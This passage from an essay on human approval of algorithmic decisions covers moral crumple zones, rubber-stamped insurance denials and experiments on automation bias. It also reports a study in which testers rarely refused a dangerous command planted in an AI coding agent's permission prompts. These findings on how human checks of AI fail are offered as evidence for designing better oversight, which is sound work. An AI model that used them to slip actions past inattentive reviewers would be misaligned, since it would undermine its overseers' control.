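Danaher warned in 2016 that a retribution gap could lead people to punish scapegoats, but by 2022 he was arguing that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. People cope with such choices by telling themselves that there was no real conflict, by leaving the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with the consequences. Leaving it to someone else usually just moves the distress to that person. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one could spare everybody, but only if people then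 stop looking for a human to hold responsible.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to think reliable. He also wants people to keep making enough hard decisions themselves to maintain their capacity for moral judgement.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that delegating a decision does not reduce one's responsibility for the result. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they chose that way of dividing it. Danaher answers that a person can be blameless for delegating a choice that they would deserve blame for making. He adds that arguably no one should be held responsible for the outcome of a truly tragic choice. But if that is so, the managers would deserve no blame for dividing the budget themselves either. Using the machine would then spare them guilt and unfair criticism, which is a benefit, but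 it would not create the gap.

A more practical worry is that organisations will use machines to hide their part in a harm. Danaher discusses Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham's charge that Facebook did this when anti-Semitic advertisements appeared on its platform. The company pointed to the complexity of its recommendation system, although it controlled the system and profited from the advertisements. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that anyone who uses a machine to escape blame is indirectly to blame for what it does. That seems right, but outsiders may find it hard to prove what the organisation intended.

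Most of the caseworker's decisions are not tragic, because the law either entitles a family to benefits or does not. She would face a tragic choice if she had an emergency fund that could help only 50 of 80 equally needy families. Danaher's argument might then support letting a machine choose. Requiring her to approve its choices would partly defeat the purpose, because she would again be the person who turned 30 families away.

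Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring gave a broader argument for welcoming gaps in 2023. They hold that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, whether or not it distresses her. That is one reason to let machines make decisions in which people would be likely to do wrong, even if the decisions are not tragic. The reason is not decisive, and it concerns the decision-maker's interests, while the person harmed may lose someone who would have had to answer for the harm. The caseworker would be better off without 120 chances a day to wrong a family. Her agency could also protect her by giving her fewer files and more time for each, which would make the families safer too.

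## The view that human approval mostly shifts blame

The agency could protect the caseworker by giving her fewer files, but it has little reason to if her signature already protects the agency. People who hold the fifth view think that organisations usually run the process at the machine's pace and add a person to sign the results, which lets them say a human made every decision. When a decision turns out badly, the signer is the easiest person to find, although she may have had no say in how much time she got or which tool she used. A manager may add a reviewer in good faith and still leave her to take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

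### Moral crumple zones

The best-known version of this view comes from the anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A330, whose controls work through a computer that normally overrides unsafe moves. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, without the computer's protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back to climb, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing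 the nose down, but he kept pulling up.

The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

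The French investigators listed several causes, including feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of monitoring, and they lose skills they seldom use. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, even though computers do most of the flying.

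The pilots did make an elementary mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to avoid it. Her case therefore shows people who were partly at fault taking too large a share of the blame. On Kiener's view, the pilots' fault does not reduce the fault of whoever delayed replacing the tubes. But that helps only if people keep looking for others at fault after they have identified the pilots. Elish observes that "human error" usually means an error by the operator, although designers' errors are human errors too.

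Her example of a self-driving car is closer to a reviewer's position. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had not recognised the pedestrian as a person, and the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that he might seek charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Police later said she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, which she may have deserved, although her carelessness had not disabled the brakes.

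A few well-chosen accidents can't show how common this is, and Elish describes one in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians operating it could tell only from patients' reports of pain. The news came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before anyone has investigated.

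### Liable without being in control

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) describes "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise automated process. Its examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. The law tends to treat a decision as either a machine's or a person's. Rules for automated decisions may stop applying once a person takes part, however little that person does, while rules for human decisions assume that someone really decided. An organisation can therefore avoid the rules for automated decisions by adding a reviewer, who then carries the liability under the rules for human ones. Wagner proposes looking at the reviewer's circumstances, such as how much time she has, her qualifications and her authority to change the result.

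Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, in *Strange Loops* (2019), distinguish whether a person is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be. A service may look automated while hidden workers do much of the job, or a decision may look like a person's when a machine made it. The second mismatch matters more for the caseworker's letter. A family who think an official studied their file may conclude an appeal is hopeless, when a second look might have turned up the missing document. Voters also can't object to automation they don't know about. These harms do not depend on anyone blaming the caseworker, so an agency could promise never to discipline her and still mislead the family.

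Rules often require a human in the loop without saying what the human is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine jobs that such a person might have. These include correcting errors, keeping things running when the machine fails, giving reasons, treating people with dignity, and slowing the process down. The person might also be there to take the liability, or just to preserve a job. Someone well placed to do one of these jobs may be badly placed to do another.

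The caseworker needs documents and time to correct errors, but she can take the blame as long as her name is on the decision. If an agency never says which of these is her job, it can promise the public that she corrects errors while funding only the time she needs to sign.

### Signing denials in bulk

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those the company considered acceptable for the treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50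 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. At that speed, the caseworker would finish her 120 files in under two and a half minutes. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing each for three minutes would have taken her about three years of full-time work.

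A proper review can cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to examine them. The doctors' signatures saved money by letting it deny those claims without a proper review. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that PXDX claims were not reviewed by "a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

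Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Muney said the list screened out claims that Cigna was entitled to deny. The time spent on each case doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. But if the former employees' account is right, the doctors could not have known either, which makes this a very clear case of nominal approval.

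Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a letter with Dopke's signature refusing to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency would be hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only five per cent of people to appeal a PXDX denial.

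The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members have since sued the company in federal court in California, accusing it of failing to review claims in the "thorough, fair, and objective" way that state rules require. The suit is against Cigna, so in this case the doctors' signatures have not kept blame away from the company. They seem to have deflected blame better before the story came out, when a patient could see only a doctor's name and the words "medically necessary".

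The doctors also differ from Elish's operators. They knew they were not opening the files, and Cigna needed them for their licences, so it isn't obviously unfair to blame them as well. The case is better evidence that approval can protect an organisation than that the approver is a victim.

### Reasons for refusing only

A system can also make approval easier than refusal without removing the choice. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases for immigration decisions or enforcement. Home Office training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, the EU Settlement Scheme and deportations. *Automating the hostile environment*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in October 2024, described how officials had to explain themselves if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. They could also change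 a rejection for longer than an acceptance.

In a more reassuring account, quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff may accept or reject each one, and that they have no targets for doing either. *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024) reported the government's position that a human remains responsible for each decision.

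Asking people to explain rejections may be reasonable, since the people who maintain a tool need to know where it goes wrong. But the rule makes disagreeing take longer. If the caseworker needed two minutes to write up each refusal, then on a three-minute quota she would have to take most of another family's time to do it. When accepting is the only way to keep up, caseworkers are under pressure to accept even without a target for acceptances. Acceptance also leaves less of a record. When a migrant later asks why an official accepted the tool's output, the agency may have no written reason to show them, even though the government holds that official responsible. An agency could correct the imbalance by asking for a short reason either way.

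The published material does not show how often officials accept bad recommendations, so the worry about rubber-stamping rests mainly on the design. Lawyers for migrants have given some evidence from practice. In a statement published by Privacy International, they said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons, including in immigration detention cases. Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool. In *Automated Discrimination*, an October report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) includes IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

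### How a safeguard can make things worse

Ben Green surveys 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. Green bases this claim on experiments about whether reviewers catch errors. It goes further than the cases so far, which might only show that some organisations do oversight badly. If Green is right, the policies give false reassurance. A government can adopt a tool that would otherwise be too inaccurate or controversial by promising that a person will check its results. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

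On this argument, adding a reviewer can leave people worse off than having none. Suppose an agency proposed to issue benefit decisions with a five per cent error rate and no human check. Legislators would probably object and might insist on a better tool. If the agency adds a caseworker who has three minutes to review each file, the objection becomes much weaker, even though nobody has shown that the review reduces errors.

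In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) sees the same risk in current American policy, where human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in government. Spatola, a social psychologist, attributes the risk only partly to reviewer bias. When targets are tight, managers approve of the tool and it has usually been helpful, it is also rational for officials to rely on it. Human oversight can then become what Spatola calls "procedural theater".

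### Oversight that could work

Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all of this and reply that it describes bad oversight. In van Terheyden's case, a human check on the refusal worked. The outside reviewer had the medical record, did not work for Cigna and could overturn the decision.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out what such a person needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They hold that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions:

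- *Causal power*: she can make enough of a difference to the system and its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she can find out what she needs to know about the situation.
- *Self-control*: she can decide what to do and carry it out, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted, for example.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants what a person in her role should want, and is not just trying to get through the queue.

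Causal power and epistemic access closely resemble the control and knowledge conditions for blame. According to *Don't blame me*, Sterz and colleagues link effective oversight to moral responsibility and reject oversight that rests on "pseudo-choices". The caseworker would have a pseudo-choice if refusing a draft just sent the file back to the same tool, which then produced the same letter. The link also partly answers the charge that human approval shifts blame. An overseer who meets all four conditions could usually have prevented the harm, so it may be fair to blame her if she lets it through. If she could not meet them, she is a poor safeguard and, for much the same reason, usually has an excuse.

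The caseworker has causal power over each letter but much less over the day's work as a whole, since she can't change the quota or the tool. She clearly lacks epistemic access, because she has no time to open the documents and doesn't know where the tool tends to go wrong. Even if she began the day conscientiously, her self-control is doubtful by the ninetieth file.

She probably means well, and she may want every family to get what the law allows. But the agency counts the files she finishes, which could weaken her intentions over the years. Cigna similarly sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled.

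These failures are not defects in the caseworker, and training alone would not remove them. The agency could remove most of them, but only by giving up some of the time it bought the tool to save. Good design may therefore not be enough to answer the critics. Effective oversight is possible, but nominal approval takes less time, and the two can look the same in the records.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the justification and reject it. Spatola suggests checks that would supply some of the evidence, including checking whether the work leaves realistic time for scrutiny and testing whether people still notice failures after long use.

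The benefits agency could run a simple test of the caseworker's review by slipping drafts with known errors into her ordinary pile, both early and late in the day, and counting how many she stops before they go out. If she misses most of them at three minutes each, the quota probably leaves her too little time, and the agency should stop telling families that her review protects them.

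## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The arguments on almost every side of the dispute depend on whether reviewers would catch errors planted as a test. Ben Green's case against human oversight depends on the claim that reviewers mostly miss errors. Anyone who blames the caseworker for the family's letter assumes that a reasonably careful person in her position would have stopped it. Researchers have run similar tests on programmers, teachers and doctors. Most of the results are discouraging, although some professionals make the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight.

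*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she follows a draft that wrongly puts a family's income over the limit. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a problem, such as a missing medical certificate, because the tool did not flag it.

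### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked for permission by default before running a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

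Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or habit may explain the fall, though the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that normally makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures while announcing a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check.

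In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Plans are easier to judge than single commands and come up less often, and people may reject one simply because they have changed their minds about what they want. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Developers who have read the plan closely may see little point in reading the commands. Skipping them saves time as long as the agent keeps to its plan, but it does not protect against a command the plan did not mention.

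The caseworker has only the equivalent of the permission prompts. She sees 120 finished letters a day, but nobody asks her to approve the rules the tool uses to draft them.

### Teachers and doctors

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested teachers with a grading error that was easy to see. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had, then asked all of them to grade the exercise themselves.

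When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the grade was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference.

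An extra 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is a modest effect. It seems more worrying that the teachers corrected so little under either label. The harsh grade was three points too low, and even teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake were still nearly 1.5 points from the fair grade on average, with the correct answers in front of them. Much of the problem may therefore come from starting with someone else's grade, whether a person or a machine produced it. The experiment was also easier than real marking, because each teacher graded only one exercise and had a list of correct answers, which teachers normally don't have.

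The direction of the effect is still a concern for the caseworker, because a letter that wrongly cuts off benefits is more like a harsh grade than a generous one. If officials defer to harsh machine outputs as these teachers did, they will be least likely to catch the errors that hurt families most.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which doctors could learn from the results of their decisions. In the first, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients. They chose whether to give each patient an invented drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

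Participants gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

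The physicians' choices made the labels harder to test. Because they treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, they saw fewer of them recover after taking the drug. A caseworker who opens documents only when a draft looks odd has a similar problem, since she will rarely discover errors in drafts that looked fine. She may also get less feedback than the physicians, because she learns of a mistake only if the family appeals and somebody tells her the result.

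Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. The researchers recruited the physicians online and relied on them to report their own profession. The physicians had no patient histories and no information on whether anyone had validated the AI, so it was reasonable for them to trust the label at first. The experiments also had no comparison group that saw labels from a human, and earlier work by the same team found a similar pattern when members of the public used labels that were not described as coming from an AI. The experiments are good evidence that a confident label can outweigh what people see for themselves, but weaker evidence that a label sways people more because it comes from an AI.

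A reviewer who is unsure can also decline to decide, for example by sending the file to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it, yet were nearly twice as confident.

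When correct answers were rewarded and wrong ones penalised, people followed the AI less and declined to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. Holding reviewers accountable might have a similar effect. Because the AI's advice was always wrong, these experiments do not show whether AI advice helps overall. They do suggest that the caseworker may be less likely to think "I can't tell from this file" when she already has a finished letter in front of her.

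### When the machine gives its reasons

Having the tool explain each draft to help her could instead make her more deferential, as several news reports have warned in recent years. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, for instance, describes a field experiment, evidently the one reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and several co-authors, 2025). In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

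Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, particularly when it advised rejection. According to iStart, evaluators who also saw the AI's rationales were even more likely to follow its advice to reject, including when that advice was wrong, so they turned down more good ideas. Evaluators with AI still screened better than those working alone, whether or not they saw rationales, but the rationales did not improve their decisions further.

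Other experiments also suggest that explanations make people accept more of an AI's recommendations without helping them tell good ones from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes work by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. In an experiment with 752 people acting as hiring managers, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing the AI's reasoning increased their trust in it but led them to use less of their own unique knowledge.

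SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. These figures need caution because the researchers revised their paper in August 2026 and reported that the differences in catching errors across their four conditions were not statistically significant (p = .055). They also removed the word "persuasion" from the title and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

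Explanations can also help reviewers disagree with a machine. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders, using an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Reviewers can apparently prefer not to know the reasons for an output if knowing might oblige them to act against their own interests.

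*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain some of these mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the caseworker's draft says "March income was over the limit" and links to the payslip, she can check that in seconds. Three smooth paragraphs about the household's circumstances would take longer to check than her quota allows, and might only make her more comfortable skipping the check.

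### Professionals who trust the machine too little

People who are given an accurate machine's output often do worse than the machine does alone. Automation bias can't fully explain this, because people who simply relied too much on the machine would do at least about as well as it does. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they shifted their judgements towards them, but on average their accuracy did not improve.

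The average conceals two effects that cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was confident, mainly that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation bias" when *b* is larger than *d*, meaning the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgement. They found the reverse, which they call "automation neglect".

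They also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. This mistake can make a radiologist move too far towards the AI's prediction even when she gives it too little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 6, but most of its evidence comes from a shadow she has already taken into account, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, giving a probability of about 27 per cent. If she treats the prediction as independent but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, and arrives at 38 per cent.

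This complicates the charge that reviewers simply trust machines too much. It also casts doubt on urging scepticism as a remedy, since that would have made these radiologists neglect the AI's predictions even more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The radiologists did have something to contribute, because the patient's clinical history improved their accuracy and the AI did not use it.

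The radiologists had no time limit and averaged 2.8 minutes per patient, close to the caseworker's three. But they had everything they needed on one screen, while she has to look for it. They were also using a probability to help them make a diagnosis, not approving a finished report, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about approval.

Fact-checkers have shown a similar reluctance. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes giving them an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone.

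People can also spoil good work by changing it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were given professional tasks and randomly assigned one of 13 AI models or none. Experts graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with it averaged about 4.35, however good the model was. The best models scored above 6 working alone, so people who used them ended up with worse results than the models produced by themselves. People did improve on the weaker models' answers, which would have scored about 3.3 to 3.7 unaided.

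Merali concludes that people brought the output closer to their own level. But the participants did the tasks with a chatbot rather than reviewing finished drafts, and some may have prompted it badly or hardly used it. They had a reason to try, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, but the trial does not show what they would have done if asked only to approve or reject the best model's answer.

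Where people intervene matters as much as how often. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment in which 292 students predicted other people's scores in a mathematics test. Students who could adjust a recommendation made the predictions less accurate overall. They were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than ones with small errors, although large errors are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

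*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) shows that similar overall scores can hide different mistakes. Panels of three people and an AI model judged the same AI outputs. The panels were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the model 65.3 per cent, but someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that AI assistance barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 61.7 per cent with one assistant and 64.5 per cent with another. Where the AI was wrong, people reached the right verdict 20.6 per cent of the time with its help, compared with 36.7 per cent when working alone. Gains where the AI was right roughly offset this loss. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern on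 122 difficult questions. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong.

The caseworker may know things that the tool does not, but reading its draft first may keep her from using them. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The caseworker would then have to work through the file herself, though, and the agency bought the tool to avoid that work.

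### What an approval rate can show

Managers usually have a much simpler figure than any of these, which is how often reviewers approve drafts. That rate depends on how many drafts are wrong, how many of those the reviewer detects, and how many good drafts she rejects by mistake, so a very high rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping.

Rejection rate = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share right × false-rejection rate)

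Suppose the caseworker catches 13.6 per cent of errors, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and refuses 2 per cent of good drafts. Five per cent of her drafts are wrong, so she rejects (0.05 × 0.136) + (0.95 × 0.02), or about 2.6 per cent, of all drafts and approves about 97 per cent. A perfect reviewer whose tool is wrong 3 per cent of the time would also approve 97 per cent, and someone who refuses every fortieth file without reading any would approve about the same share.

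| Reviewer | Drafts wrong | Errors detected | Good drafts refused | Approved | Wrong letters sent per 120 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker, at the testers' detection rate | 5% | 13.6% | 2% | 97.4% | 5.2 |
| Perfect reviewer with a better tool | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97.0% | 0 |
| Someone who refuses every fortieth file unread | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 5.9 |

An approval rate alone, including Anthropic's 97 per cent, therefore cannot show that people approve outputs without checking them. If almost all commands in ordinary use are harmless, attentive users should approve almost all of them. The planted command is the reason to doubt users' attention.

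The caseworker's refusals would not be very reassuring either. On these figures, she refuses about three drafts a day, and on average fewer than one of them is wrong. The rest are good drafts that she has delayed, including some that would have given a family its money.

An agency can learn more from an approval rate if it also knows the tool's error rate, for example from having specialists recheck a random sample of files. Even if every refusal is correct, the caseworker catches only as many errors as the number of drafts she refuses. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and she refuses 2.6 per cent, she is catching at most about half of the errors. If she refused only 0.5 per cent, she would be catching at most a tenth, and the agency would know that most wrong letters were getting through, but it would not know why.

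### What planted errors could show

The agency also cannot find out by asking its reviewers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Several decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the option it favoured in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

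Neither option was wrong, so these specialists had not missed an error. But a caseworker could sincerely say she had judged a file herself, and give good reasons, when the tool had supplied both the judgement and the reasons. Reports of noticing errors are similarly hard to interpret. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who had been warned said they had detected errors in an AI's results, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had not been warned. Most people in both groups had noticed that the AI could make mistakes, which is different from catching a particular one.

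Planting errors in drafts directly measures how often reviewers catch them, but the agency also needs to know how often they reject good drafts, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes the same point about tests of AI use in general.

Planting one error per person, as in Anthropic's study, gives a fair estimate of a large group's detection rate but provides almost no information about any individual's. To estimate one caseworker's rate to within about ten percentage points, an agency would need roughly 100 planted errors, which would take ten working weeks at two a day. Pooling results from 20 caseworkers would give an estimate for the whole office within a few days.

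The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones. A letter addressed to the wrong family is easy to catch, so including it would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. A more useful test would include drafts that look sound until someone checks the payslips. Even then, an agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of, so a good result would not rule out harm from an error nobody had reason to expect. Caseworkers who know about the test may also read more carefully, which would distort the measurement but probably help the families.

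The agency could learn most by varying the test conditions, such as the time allowed per file. If caseworkers catch 15 per cent of planted errors at three minutes per file and 70 per cent at ten, the quota is the main obstacle. If they still catch few errors at ten minutes, they may lack training or access to the right documents.

These results would also help in deciding who is to blame. If the caseworker stops hardly any planted errors while her colleagues stop most of them under the same quota, that is some evidence that she is careless. If nobody in the office can stop them, a manager who has seen the results can no longer say that he expected her to catch the error in the family's letter.

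## When is choosing among outputs a real choice?

Even a caseworker who catches every planted error decides only whether to send a letter the tool wrote. Her agency might try to give her a larger part in the decision by having the tool draft several letters for each family and letting her pick one. The effect would depend partly on the options and partly on how she comes to prefer one.

### Six options, two options, one

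*Don't blame me* reports an experiment on how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. The researchers had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Some participants could choose freely. For the others, an AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It left the correct action available on the first nine flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

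People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer a *pseudo-choice*, which looks like a choice but gives the person no real influence over what matters. Like Sterz and colleagues, they think such oversight should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act. The option to reject every action was a small example in the experiment. Everyone had this option, even people with only one action to choose from, but participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because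 doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

A benefits agency could easily create a pseudo-choice by accident. Suppose the tool gives the caseworker two letters for the family, one formal and one warmer, and both cut off the benefits. She can choose the tone, but she has no more say over the benefits than with one draft. She would have a real choice if she had time to find out which outcome was right, and if either one of the letters continued the benefits or rejecting both sent the file to somebody who could make a new decision.

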